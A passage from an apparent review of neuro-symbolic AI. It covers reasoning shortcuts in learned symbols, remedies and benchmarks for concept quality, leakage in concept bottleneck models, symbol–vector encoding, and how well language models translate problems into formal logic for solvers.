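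The map is fixed and simple, so it cannot supply the concept itself. If the trained network also passes the test on new pairs, its answer depends on the chosen neuron in the way the algorithm requires. This makes the method attractive for hybrid models, whose designers care more about having a usable concept than about whether it would have arisen untaught. Because the network was taught the concept, success is not evidence of what ordinary training produces. The method also needs an algorithm specified in advance. For photographs, it needs concept labels as well, because the correct answer after a swap depends on whether the source image shows stripes.

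### What would settle a given case

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez used their stripe probe on GoogLeNet only to read activations, so it is a good case for planning a test of whether the network uses the concept. The probe's direction should come from photographs labelled for stripes, without any training on the network's answers, so that it isn't fitted to steer the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' edits through text meet this condition, since their reconstructor was trained only to match activations. If the network uses the concept, writing "striped" into its activations for photographs of plain horses should change its answer to "zebra", even for breeds and backgrounds that the probe has never seen. The edited activations should also lie close to those of real zebras, so that the result reflects the network's normal operation.

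The same procedure should fail for a made-up rule, such as "a horse facing left is a zebra", even though a probe could probably detect which way an animal faces. It should also fail in a copy of the network with random weights. Finally, removing all the information about stripes that a refitted probe can detect should make the network confuse zebras with horses without changing its accuracy on teapots.

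If all of this held, it would be hard to argue that the probe had supplied the concept. If the network classified horses as zebras only when the edit used a flexible map trained on the network's answers, the experiment would show that information about stripes reaches that layer, but not that the network uses it. A failed edit would be less conclusive, because the network might encode stripes in a form that the probe can't write.

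## Whether learned symbols mean what their names say

Some hybrid models certainly use their symbols. A DeepProbLog program for addition sums the two digits its network predicts, so the answer depends only on those digits. But the training labels give only the sum, which may allow reasoning shortcuts. For example, a symbol named "3" could respond to some other digit while the sums are still correct.

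### Twenty-seven ways to obey a traffic rule

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of research on these shortcuts, use an example from BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images. In a simplified version, a car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network turns each image into two yes-or-no symbols, "pedestrian" and "red light", and the fixed rule turns these into an action. Training supplies only the correct action. Three networks could report the following symbols:

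| What is on the road | Intended network | Swapped network | Network that calls everything a red light | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | neither | neither | neither | go |
| pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | red light | stop |
| red light only | red light | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| both | both | both | red light | stop |

All three networks always choose the right action, so the training labels can't distinguish them. To fit the labels, a network must report the empty road as "neither", because only that report leads to "go". For each of the other three scenes, it can give any of the three reports that lead to "stop". So 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of the 4⁴ = 256 possible maps from scenes to reports fit the labels, and only one of the 27 is the intended one. More images of the same four scenes wouldn't help, because all 27 maps give the right action for each scene.

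The number of possible maps drops sharply if each symbol may depend only on its own object, for example because one network receives only the part of the image with the traffic light and another receives only the part with the people. Both symbols must still be off for an empty road, so each symbol is off whenever its object is absent. When there is a pedestrian but no red light, the "red light" symbol is therefore off, and "pedestrian" must be on for the car to stop. By the same argument, "red light" must be on when there is a red light but no pedestrian, so only the intended map remains.

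This argument holds only if some training images show pedestrians and no red light. If pedestrians in the training data cross only when the light is red, a network that never detects them also fits every label.

A network that reads each object separately can still learn the wrong meanings for its symbols. Marra and colleagues describe a task with three images of digits, where the only training signal is that the first two digits must add up to the third. A network can satisfy this by calling every digit 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. Suppose the same network reads each image separately, and φ(n) is the digit it reports for an image of n. If the training data include every sum up to 9, then 0 + 0 = 0 forces φ(0) = 0, and the sums 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and so on force φ(n) = n × φ(1). Since φ(9) can't exceed 9, φ(1) is either 0 or 1. So only the intended reading and the all-zero reading fit, and one labelled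 image of a 1 would rule out the all-zero reading.

### What a wrong meaning affects

Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts are harmless if the only goal is valid, accurate answers under training conditions. They matter when someone relies on the symbols themselves.

Explanations are the simplest case. The swapped network stops for a pedestrian and gives a red light as the reason, although the image contains none. An engineer who trusted this explanation might look for a fault in the traffic-light detector.

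Reusing the symbols with a different rule can be dangerous. Suppose an emergency vehicle may pass red lights but must still stop for pedestrians. With the swapped network, the vehicle would drive towards a pedestrian, because the network outputs only a red light. Of the 27 maps, 15 would make the vehicle drive on in at least one of the two scenes with a pedestrian. With another 8, it would always stop for pedestrians but would also stop at a red light on an otherwise empty road. Only 4, including the intended map, would give the right action in every scene. The other three are wrong about the red light only in scenes with a pedestrian, where the vehicle has to stop anyway. How much a shortcut matters therefore depends on which distinctions the new task needs.

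A shortcut can also spread when training continues. Marconato and colleagues describe a network that already confuses pedestrians with red lights and then has to learn that cars stop at stop signs. It may learn to report stop signs as red lights too, since this also gives the right action.

Formal verification tries to prove that a system always satisfies some property, such as "whenever there is a pedestrian, the car stops". If a verifier takes the meaning of "pedestrian" from the network's own symbol, it can prove this property for the network that calls everything a red light, because that network's "pedestrian" symbol never turns on. The proof would be valid but would not show that the car stops for real pedestrians.

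### When the labels determine the meanings

Marconato and colleagues describe shortcuts with three functions. The network f turns an input x into probabilities for the possible combinations of concepts, and the rule β turns a combination into an answer. The concept remapping α connects the true concepts g to the reported ones:

α(g) = the average of f(x) over all inputs x whose true concepts are g.

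The intended α leaves every combination unchanged. A shortcut is any other α for which β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data. If the data contain all combinations and the network can learn any map, one can count the all-or-nothing maps that satisfy this equation. An answer that follows from M combinations contributes a factor of M^M, so the traffic rule gives 3³ × 1¹ = 27. The rule "exactly one of the two images shows a 1" gives 2² × 2² = 16. Even if the network reads each image separately, this rule leaves one shortcut, which swaps 0 and 1.

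A network may also mix several maps, for example by giving "pedestrian" and "red light" equal probability. Bortolotti and others proved in 2025 that ruling out every all-or-nothing shortcut can also rule out the mixtures. Their theorem assumes that each image has definite concepts and that these alone determine the answer. It also assumes that the system becomes less certain of its answer when it splits probability between combinations of concepts that give different answers. Probabilistic methods such as DeepProbLog meet this last condition, as do Logic Tensor Networks with suitable fuzzy operators. Under these assumptions, if no all-or-nothing shortcut exists, a network that fits the answers as well as possible must have learned the right concepts.

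The number of shortcuts depends on the prior knowledge (the rule itself), the training data, the loss, and the kind of network. If the rule gave each of the four scenes a different label, there would be no shortcuts. Leaving pedestrians without red lights out of the training data raises the number of maps from 27 to 36, because the network could then report that scene in any of the four ways. The loss can exclude some maps by requiring more than the right answer, for example that the image can be redrawn from the symbols. The kind of network limits which maps training can produce. If the network reads the pedestrian and the light separately, only 16 maps are possible for the traffic rule, and 15 of them give a wrong action for some scene.

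The choice between fuzzy logic, probabilities and abductive learning isn't among the four. All these methods apply the rule in the same way when a network gives every symbol a probability of 0 or 1, so they have the same all-or-nothing shortcuts. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) nevertheless concludes from experiments that the way a system connects rules to a network is critical for avoiding shortcuts. Both findings can hold, because the connection can affect which solution training reaches even if it doesn't change which solutions exist.

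### How far answers can guarantee concepts

Yang and others showed in 2024 that a low error rate on answers does not in general guarantee a low error rate on concepts. They count how many combinations of concepts each answer rules out, and average this over the answers in the data. In the traffic example, "go" rules out three combinations and "stop" rules out one, so if both are equally common the average is 2. Unless the average reaches its maximum, here 3, some network has zero loss on the answers but unbounded loss on the concepts, because the concept loss keeps growing as the probability of the true concepts approaches zero.

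That result assumes a network that can learn any map. Wang and others (2023) obtained a more favourable result for tasks in which a single network reads k parts of the input separately. They require that when all k parts show the same symbol, the answer determines which symbol it is. Adding two digits meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on all have different sums. Deciding whether exactly one of two images shows a 1 doesn't meet it, because two zeros and two ones both give "no". When the condition holds, the concept error is at most proportional to the answer error raised to the power 1/k.

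The exponent arises because some errors affect the answer only when they happen together. Suppose a network misreads 10% of threes as fives, independently for each image. It then misreads both images in a pair of threes 1% of the time. If only these double errors affect the answer, the network can have an answer error of 1% and a concept error of 10%. With k digits, the number of training examples needed to guarantee a concept error of ε grows roughly as 1/εᵏ, so halving the error takes about 4 times as many examples with two digits and 16 times as many with four.

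He and Li (2025) treat the possible meanings as solutions to a constraint problem defined by the rule and the data, and find that a task is learnable if and only if the problem has exactly one solution. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach and traces the extra solutions to symmetries. One common source is data that split into parts that share no symbols, so meanings in one part can change without affecting the others.

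The number of maps grows too quickly to check a real task by hand. Two yes-or-no concepts allow 256 maps, three allow about 17 million, and four allow about 2 × 10¹⁹. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a program called countrss that translates the question into a logical formula with one solution for each map that fits. A standard solver then estimates the number of solutions. This works before anyone has trained a network, but for practical reasons it assumes separate reading, so the estimate can miss shortcuts available to a network that processes the whole image.

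### Measuring concepts as well as answers

Concept accuracy is the obvious measure of whether a network has learned the intended meanings. If the four traffic scenes are equally common, the three networks from the first table score as follows:

| Network | Correct actions | "Pedestrian" correct | "Red light" correct | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intended | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| swapped | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
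| everything is a red light | 100% | 50% | 75% | 0.5 |

Collapse is the share of possible reports that the network never produces. It detects networks that merge concepts but not those that only swap them. Averaged over all 27 maps, the network reports the whole scene correctly only half the time, although it always takes the right action.

Trained networks do learn shortcuts. In the coin experiment with DeepProbLog, most of the runs that found a solution had learned one. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) notes that systems trained only on answers can be almost perfectly accurate because of such shortcuts. Answer accuracy on ordinary test data does not help detect them.

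rsbench, a benchmark suite from Bortolotti and colleagues, tests concepts directly. Its eight tasks range from equations with handwritten digits to traffic scenes with 20 related concepts and four possible actions. In one task, the model must decide whether pictures of coloured shapes all follow the same pattern. A network may confuse shape with colour if either is enough to get the right answer. For most tasks, rsbench can produce test data with new combinations of concepts, where wrong meanings are most likely to lead to wrong answers. Bortolotti and colleagues conclude from their tests that learning high-quality concepts is "a far-from-solved problem", both for hybrid models and for ordinary networks.

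### What each remedy removes

A small task from Marconato and colleagues makes it possible to compare remedies by counting. The training data contain only two pairs of images, 4 and 5 with the sum 9, and 3 and 2 with the sum 5. One network reads each image separately and may assign any digit from 0 to 9 to each of the four shapes. There are ten ways to get 9 and six ways to get 5, so 60 readings fit. For example, the network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Going through the 60 readings gives the effect of each addition to the training:

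| Addition to the training | Readings that still fit |
|---|---|
| none | 60 |
| different digits must get different symbols, so that the images can be reconstructed | 36 |
| a label for whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| a label for the product | 4 |
| labels for both of these | 1 |
| two more pairs, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |
| digit labels for the 4 and the 3 | 1 |

Neither the sum nor the product depends on the order of the digits, so even when both are given, the network can still exchange 4 with 5, 3 with 2, or both pairs. The label for the larger digit removes these last three alternatives. Marconato and colleagues write instead that the sum and the product together already leave only the intended reading.

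Labelling concepts is the most dependable remedy, and in this task two labels are enough because the sums determine the other two digits. Many more labels are needed when a network processes a whole street scene at once, because it can learn the labelled combinations of concepts and still misidentify the rest. Ruling out every shortcut may then require labels for every combination, and 20 yes-or-no concepts have up to about a million combinations. A pretrained image-and-language model could provide labels with little manual work, but such models sometimes misidentify even basic concepts.

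Training on several tasks requires finding tasks that complement each other and getting labels for each one. In the table, the product removes many more readings than the comparison does. Another option is to add rules. For example, a rule could say that red and green lights can't be on together. A network that reports a pedestrian at a green light as a red light would then break that rule. This doesn't work for addition, because any new rule would change what addition means.

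Reconstruction needs no labels, but it requires a second network to redraw the input from the symbols. It rules out the reading in which every digit is 0, but not readings that only swap digits. Marconato and colleagues consider reconstruction impractical for street scenes, because redrawing a pedestrian first requires separating the person from the background. Contrastive learning trains a network to give the same symbols to slightly altered copies of an image and different symbols to other images. It has a similar effect to reconstruction and is easier to train, but there is no proof that it reduces the number of shortcuts.

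Prototypes reduce the number of concept labels needed. A network represents each image as a vector, and a few labelled images provide a typical vector, or prototype, for each concept. New images get the concept with the nearest prototype. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image per digit to choose between readings that otherwise fit equally well. Andolfi and Giunchiglia proved in 2025 that such examples can remove as many shortcuts as full concept labels, provided the images of each concept form a separate cluster. This condition is plausible for handwritten digits but less so for concepts that rarely appear alone or have no typical appearance.

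Reading each object separately is easy when digits come as separate images. In a street scene, someone has to mark each object or a detector has to find it, and the detector's mistakes then affect the concepts. Separating objects also doesn't separate concepts that describe the same object, such as its shape and colour.

The evidence for these remedies is weakest where shortcuts matter most. In the comparison by Marconato and colleagues, none of the four remedies tested on BDD-OIA, including concept labels and prototypes, removed every shortcut. Three other remedies, including contrastive learning and adding rules, had no results on any of the benchmarks compared.

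Researchers can sometimes rename symbols after training instead. If a network always reads 4 as 8 and 8 as 4, a few labelled images are enough to detect the exchange and swap the names. But if it calls every digit 0, renaming can't recover the lost distinctions between digits.

### Networks that signal their own ambiguity

When the available remedies leave several meanings possible, a network's probabilities could at least reflect the uncertainty about the affected symbols. For a scene with only a pedestrian, the traffic labels are consistent with the reports "pedestrian", "red light" and "both". *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the desired result as equal probability for all the possibilities that the data can't distinguish. Each report would then have a probability of ⅓, so the symbols "pedestrian" and "red light" would each have a probability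 of ⅔.

Many hybrid models can't represent this, because they predict each symbol independently given the image. If each symbol has probability ⅔, the car would fail to stop with probability ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9, because both symbols would be off. With independent symbols, the car is certain to stop only if at least one symbol has probability 1. Training on correct actions therefore pushes the network to be certain of one symbol, even though the labels don't favour either.

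BEARS, a method from 2024, trains several networks to disagree about concepts while still giving correct answers. One network might report pedestrians as red lights, while another does the reverse. Averaging their predictions gives uncertain values for these two symbols and confident values for "green light", on which the networks agree. Five to ten networks are usually enough. Agreement doesn't prove that a symbol has the right meaning, because all the networks might have learned the same shortcut.

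NeSyDM trains only one network. It starts with every symbol hidden and reveals them in steps, so a later symbol can depend on an earlier one. If the first step sets "pedestrian" to false, the next can give "red light" a probability of 1, so the car always stops. Marconato and colleagues report that NeSyDM matches or outperforms BEARS in how well its confidence reflects its accuracy and in concept accuracy on unfamiliar data.

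Neither method by itself determines the right meaning. If a car's model is uncertain whether an image shows a pedestrian or a red light, the car still can't apply the emergency rule. But the uncertainty shows which images a person should label, and BEARS needed fewer concept labels when researchers chose images this way. Probabilities can also be used to favor some meanings from the start. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* bases these preferences on an ontology, a formal description of how concepts are related, and still needs only answer labels.

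### Concept values that carry extra information

Concept bottleneck models use concept labels during training, which prevents many shortcuts. But they usually also learn the step from concepts to answer, and that step can be wrong even if the concepts are right. Suppose a model has to decide whether the sum of two numbers is odd, and it represents each odd number as 1 and each even number as 0. If the training data never contain an even number followed by an odd one, the model can learn to subtract the second value from the first. This gives the right answer for every pair in training, but gives −1 instead of 1 for the missing pair.

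Extra information can also leak into the concept values. For example, a model might have to tell zebras from quaggas using only "striped" and "horse-like", which are both true of both animals. If the two animals are equally common, even perfect concept values would give only 50% accuracy. But the model could learn to output 0.9 for "striped" for zebras and 0.7 for quaggas, and to classify anything above 0.8 as a zebra. It would then be right every time, because the value for "striped" would also encode coat colour.

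*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy that the true concepts allow, or zero if the difference is negative. In the zebra example, leakage is 50 percentage points. A model that scores zero might still leak information, because other mistakes could keep its accuracy from exceeding this best accuracy.

Leakage can turn a user's correction into an error. Someone who sees "striped: 0.7" for a quagga might reasonably raise it to 1, since the animal is striped, which would change the answer from "quagga" to "zebra". Raising it only to a value typical of striped animals in the training data, as researchers often do, could have the same effect. Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 before computing the answer prevents this, but then the model can no longer tell the two animals apart. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept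 Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes such models, which are called hard concept bottleneck models.

Experiments show a similar trade-off. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) simulated users who replaced groups of predicted concepts with their true values. In ordinary models with graded concept values, accuracy sometimes fell as corrections increased, which the paper attributes to leakage. Models with rounded concepts started with much lower accuracy and improved slowly, but did well once most concepts were correct. Models trained with a penalty on extra information improved with every group of corrections.

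*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage doesn't necessarily make corrections less useful. It finds that several models designed to allow leakage respond to corrections at least as well as models with very little leakage. Many of these models compute two vectors for each concept from the image, one for "true" and one for "false", and a correction switches between them. Both vectors can encode the colour of the quagga's coat, so the correction doesn't erase it. These findings and the earlier ones are compatible if corrections cause harm mainly by overwriting information that the answer depends on.

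Even harmless leakage makes explanations incomplete, because a user who sees only "striped" and "horse-like" can't tell why the model answered "quagga". Leakage is more common when the list of concepts is too short for the task. Adding "brown" to the list would let the model distinguish the animals by a concept that the user can see and correct.

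## How the difficulties differ for symbolic and subsymbolic inputs

The logical rule Grandparent(X, Z) ← Parent(X, Y) ∧ Parent(Y, Z) means that a parent of a parent is a grandparent. Applied to the facts Parent(Ann, Bob) and Parent(Bob, Carla), it gives Grandparent(Ann, Carla). These facts are symbols, so the neural part of a hybrid model needs a write map to turn them into vectors. If the input is instead a photograph of the three people, it is already a list of numbers, but the model needs a read map to find the people and their relations before it can apply the rule.

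### Turning names into vectors

The simplest code for a name is a one-hot vector, which has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. With three people, Ann is (1,0,0), Bob is (0,1,0) and Carla is (0,0,1). Each person gets a distinct vector, but the vectors contain no information about them, because every pair is equally far apart. Most networks therefore use the one-hot vector to pick out a row from a table of learned numbers. That row is the name's embedding, and training adjusts it to suit the task. *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) cautions that a network with such an input can't necessarily manipulate symbols, since the symbol is only an index into the table.

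The table has rows only for names that occurred in training. Suppose someone adds the fact Parent(Carla, Dora), where Dora is a new name. The logical rule gives Grandparent(Bob, Dora) because it applies to any name, but the network has no vector for Dora. A random vector would make the network's answers about her arbitrary, and a single vector for all unknown names would make her indistinguishable from any other unknown name.

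Relations need codes too. TransE, a well-known method, represents a relation as a step from one person's vector to another's. If Ann is at (0,0) and the step for Parent is (1,0), then Bob is at (1,0) and Carla is at (2,0). Two Parent steps lead from Ann to Carla, so the step for Grandparent is (2,0), and the rule becomes vector addition. This even gives Dora a sensible position, at (3,0).

The same geometry also produces false facts. Suppose Carla's mother is Bob's wife, Cleo. One Parent step from Cleo must end at Carla, so Cleo must be at (1,0), where Bob is. One step from Ann then also leads to Cleo, which falsely makes Ann the mother of her daughter-in-law. Adding dimensions doesn't help, because the same equations hold for vectors of any length. Marra and colleagues describe a related problem with symmetric relations. Because Bob and Cleo are married to each other, the step from Bob to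 Cleo and the step back must be the same vector, so it must be zero. In practice, training satisfies these equations only approximately, so the vectors end up closer together but not identical. Other ways of encoding relations have different strengths and weaknesses, and Marra and colleagues take the variety of methods as a sign that the problem is far from solved.

### Structure, and the way back to a name

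Logic compares expressions by unification, which looks for a substitution that makes them identical. Parent(Ann, Y) and Parent(X, Bob) unify with X = Ann and Y = Bob, whereas the names Ann and Anna never match. If people are represented as vectors, their similarity is easy to measure, but there is no obvious distance below which two vectors should count as the same person.

Symbolic expressions can also grow without limit, as in "the mother of the mother of the mother of Carla", while most networks need vectors of a fixed length. A tensor product representation can store these nested expressions, but its role vectors limit the number of positions. Networks for sequences and graphs accept inputs of different sizes but still represent each element as a vector of fixed length.

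At the end, the model has to turn a vector back into an answer. Asked for Ann's grandchild, it might compute (1.8, 0.1), which is close to Carla's vector but doesn't exactly match anyone's. The model usually gives each known name a score and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Scores of 2 for Carla, 1 for Bob and 0 for Ann become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the next step needs a single name, the model can take the one with the highest score (argmax), but this choice passes no gradient back for training. A variant called Gumbel-softmax approximates a random draw from the probabilities and lets gradients pass through.

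The probabilities over the known names always add up to 1, so the model can't output "nobody" unless the designer adds that option. It also can't clearly output "two people". If Carla has a brother, each of them may get 0.5, but the model would give the same output if there were only one grandchild and the two names were equally likely.

### Finding symbols in a photograph

With a photograph, there is no problem of choosing vectors, but nothing in it is labelled "Ann" or "parent". Suppose one network names the faces and another estimates, for each pair of people, whether one is the other's parent. Even a very good network will sometimes misidentify a parent, because an aunt can look just like a mother.

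The rule needs definite facts, so a simple system accepts every relation with a probability above a threshold of 0.5. If each of the two Parent relations has a probability of 0.6, the system accepts both and concludes that Ann is Carla's grandparent. But if the two are independent, the probability that both hold is only 0.36, so the conclusion is probably false. A threshold of 0.75 would prevent this mistake, but it would also reject more true relations. It would still be too low for great-grandparents, because three independent relations at 0.76 are all true only 44% of the time.

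Systems such as DeepProbLog multiply the probabilities instead, so they would report 0.36. Multiplication also shows how perception errors accumulate. To conclude from the photograph that Ann is Carla's grandparent, the system has to read three names and two relations. If it reads each correctly 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all five right 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. Each further generation adds a name and a relation, so the figure for great-grandparents is 48%. Even for grandparents, getting everything right 90% of the time would require about 98% accuracy on each symbol.

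Real errors are often related. All five symbols are right 90% of the time if the errors all occur in the same blurred photographs, and 50% of the time if no two errors ever occur together. Independence was a good approximation for the digit reader that Manhaeve and colleagues reused for two-digit sums. Some errors do not affect the conclusion. If the network consistently calls Bob "Ben", the rule still connects Ann to Carla, so this conclusion depends on only four of the five symbols and is right at least 66% of the time. Other errors are easy to catch, such as a report that Ann and Bob are each other's parents.

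Multiplying probabilities gives a sensible result only if the network is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the symbols to which it assigns a probability of 0.9 are right. If the network is right 90% of the time but always assigns 0.99, the system calculates a 0.99⁵ = 95% chance that all five symbols are right, when the true figure is 0.9⁵ = 59%. Slight overconfidence about each symbol can therefore make the system seriously overconfident about the conclusion. A common remedy is to divide the network's scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities; here, dividing by about 2.1 would turn 0.99 into 0.90. But choosing the constant requires examples with labelled symbols, which are often missing when a hybrid model learns only from final answers.

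Photographs also don't come with a list of objects. Someone has to decide whether a portrait on the wall or a reflection in a mirror counts as a person, and a detector may miss a half-hidden face. If Bob is holding the camera, the picture shows only Ann and Carla, and the rule can't be applied because there is no one to substitute for Y. Missing objects cause particular trouble for logic programs that treat whatever they can't derive as false. A program that calls people childless when it knows of no child would wrongly call a parent childless because of one missed face.

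With several photographs, the system must also recognise the same person in different pictures, whereas in a set of facts every "Bob" is the same Bob. A network might compare faces by the distance between their vectors and treat any two less than 1 apart as the same person. If the vectors of three faces lie on a line at 0, 0.8 and 1.6, the first face matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first doesn't match the third. Identity is transitive, so the system needs a further rule for sorting faces into people.

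### Where symbols and vectors meet

Marra and colleagues group hybrid systems by how they combine symbolic and subsymbolic representations during reasoning. Most translate symbols into vectors once and then compute only with vectors. Logic Tensor Networks do this even for functions, so "mother of" takes Bob's vector and returns another vector.

Other systems alternate between symbolic and neural steps, and each part uses only its own form of representation. For example, abductive learning can start from three images of digits and the fact that some unknown operation on the first two gives the third. If the network classifies the images as 3, 5 and 8, the reasoner infers that the operation is addition. If no operation fits, the reasoner corrects the digits and the network trains on the corrected ones, as in the earlier addition example.

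A few systems keep both forms together. In the Neural Theorem Prover, every symbol has a name and a learned vector, and two different names can match more or less strongly depending on the distance d between their vectors. Ordinary logic can't apply the grandparent rule to the fact Mother(Ann, Bob) unless someone adds that mothers are parents, but the Neural Theorem Prover can match "mother" with "parent". If the degree of match is e^(−d²) and the vectors are 0.3 apart, the match is 0.91. But "father" may also be close to "mother". At a distance of 0.4, the match would be 0.85, so the system would score the incorrect conclusion that Ann is Bob's father almost as highly as the correct one that she is his parent.

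The same mechanism can learn rules. Suppose the only fact is Mother(Ann, Bob) and the question is whether Bob is Ann's child. The designer adds a template, r₁(X, Y) ← r₂(Y, X), in which r₁ and r₂ have vectors but no meaning yet. Training can move r₁ towards "child" and r₂ towards "mother", so the system learns that X is Y's child if Y is X's mother. (Marra and colleagues print this rule the other way round, but that version wouldn't answer the question.) The system could also reach the answer by wrongly learning that "child" is similar to "mother" and Ann is similar to Bob. Partial matching also requires a lot of computation. With 1,000 facts, each of the two conditions in the grandparent rule matches every fact to some degree, so the system may have to consider up to a million combinations. Later versions of the system reduce this problem.

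This grouping is based on what happens inside a system, and that doesn't determine the difficulties the system faces. Logic Tensor Networks are grouped with systems that translate symbols once, but Wagner and d'Avila Garcez applied one to photographs, where the vectors existed before any symbols did.

### How many systems have a readable middle step

Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, classified 191 studies by whether people can read the representation that links the neural and symbolic parts, and whether they can follow the decision process:

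| Linking representation | Decision process | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| implicit | implicit | 74 |
| partly explicit | partly explicit | 110 |
| only one of the two is explicit | | 3 |
| explicit | explicit | 1 |
| none needed, because both parts share one representation | explicit | 3 |

By this count, 184 of the 191 have at best a partly readable link. Zhang and Sheng describe the other seven as working from text, logical formulas, stored facts or program code, not images. This is consistent with the idea that readable symbols are easiest to keep when the input already contains them.

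The criteria are less clear than the table suggests. One system in the implicit group predicts named concepts such as colour and shape and then applies known rules to them. Zhang and Sheng call its link implicit because the network computes the concepts with unreadable weights, but this is true of almost any neural network that outputs symbols. Another system in that group uses logic circuits, which Zhang and Sheng list elsewhere as a partly explicit representation. A third uses a vector symbolic algebra, so its neural and symbolic parts share one representation, but it still gets the lowest rating because people can't read the vectors.

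Two systems that parse text into logic also get different ratings, one explicit and the other only moderately explainable. The implicit group includes Odense and d'Avila Garcez's framework for defining encodings, which isn't a model, and a paper on Bayesian image networks with no obvious symbolic part. The survey is still good evidence that fully readable systems are rare, but the split between 74 and 110 depends heavily on judgement. The ratings also measure only readability, and a readable symbol can have the wrong meaning.

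### Text as a mixed case

The sentence "Ann is Bob's mother, and Bob is Carla's father" already consists of separate words, so a model doesn't have to detect the people in it as it would in a photo. But a language model turns the words into vectors and computes with those. To apply a logical rule exactly, it has to write the sentence as a formula and pass it to a solver, a program that draws conclusions from formulas. *Logic-LM* (2023), an early system of this kind, uses different solvers for different types of problem.

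Solvers require exact symbols. Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi (2024), in *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs*, note that writing "Jompuses(x)" in one place and "Jompus(x)" in another is enough to make a solver fail. A solver also fails if the text leaves out an obvious fact, such as that mothers are parents.

Even a correct translation doesn't fit rules that follow a different convention. *FOL-Proof* (2026) compares two sets of test problems that represent "the cat" differently. One uses the name of an individual, Cat, and the other uses a property, Cat(x), that many individuals can have. The paper's tool therefore uses a separate profile of conventions for each domain.

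The names of symbols make no difference to a solver, but they matter a great deal to a language model. Beiser and Penz (2025), in *Making LLMs Reason?*, tested this on true-or-false problems with invented words, such as "Each tumpus is a wumpus". GPT-4o-mini had to translate them into answer set programming (ASP), a language of logical rules. Each prompt contained one worked example, and the researchers varied how they wrote it:

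| Worked example | Translations that run | Correct among those | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| names such as p1 and p2 | 86.0% | 49.3% | 42.4% |
| names from the problem | 90.4% | 77.9% | 70.4% |
| the same, marked as code | 91.8% | 88.5% | 81.2% |
| the same, with explanatory comments | 97.0% | 98.6% | 95.6% |

With meaningless names, the translations that ran were right about half the time, roughly what guessing would give. Wumpuses are made up, so the better names can't have helped by adding world knowledge. They probably made it easier to keep track of which symbol belonged to which word.

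### Choosing a formal language

The choice of formal language affects accuracy even when several languages can express the same problem. Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, compared four languages using seven language models and eight prompt styles. On two sets of logic problems, average accuracy was 45.8% with Pyke (a rule system for Python), 53.9% with ASP, 60.4% with NLTK's notation for first-order logic, and 65.3% with standard first-order notation. The last two differ only in notation, since a small program converts the standard notation into NLTK's and both use the same solver. The gap of five percentage points between them is small compared with the standard errors of 2.9 and 2.5. The gap of almost 20 points between Pyke and standard notation is much harder to attribute to chance.

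Some mistakes are specific to one language. ASP has two kinds of negation, written "-" and "not", and the models sometimes combined them in ways the solver can't parse. In Pyke, the models left out line breaks. Beiser and colleagues suspect that the differences partly reflect how often each language appears in the training data. That would help explain why the ranking of the languages changes from model to model. Llama-8B averaged 55% with NLTK's notation and 7% with ASP, while ASP was the best of the four for DeepSeek-R1. Lam and colleagues found a similar reversal on ProofWriter, a set of problems with facts and if-then rules. GPT-4o scored 95.7% with the theorem prover Prover9 and 74.2% with the constraint solver Z3, whereas Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 62.5% with Prover9 and 91.0% with Z3.

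The best symbolic language also depends on the problem. *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on LogicalDeduction, a set of puzzles about the order of objects. The model got 90% right when it translated them into Boolean constraints, meaning conditions on yes-or-no variables, and 42% with first-order logic. On ProofWriter, first-order logic did better, with 95.5% against 63.8% for Boolean constraints.

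The low score on the ordering puzzles mostly reflects formulas that wouldn't run. The solver could run only 32% of the first-order translations, but 89% of those gave the right answer, so it solved 28% of the puzzles. The reported 42% fits exactly if Wang and colleagues scored the puzzles whose formulas wouldn't run as one-in-five guesses. They then asked GPT-4 to choose a language for each problem. On a mixed set of 300 problems, this gave 96.0%, compared with 79.7% for first-order logic throughout. Most of the gain seems to come from recognising the type of problem, since using the best language for each of the three sources would have averaged 94.8% on the full test sets, compared with 95.7% for choosing problem by problem.

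Some of these differences may disappear with stronger models. DeepSeek-32B's best score was 99.2% when it answered directly and 96.0% when it used any of the four formal languages, so it didn't need a solver on the easier problems. But other differences come from what a language can express. For example, suppose a rule says that parents are their child's guardians unless a court has removed them, and the only stated fact is that Ann is Bob's parent. In ASP, it follows that Ann is Bob's guardian, because nothing indicates that a court has removed her. This doesn't follow in ordinary first-order logic, since a court might have removed her even if the stated facts don't include it.

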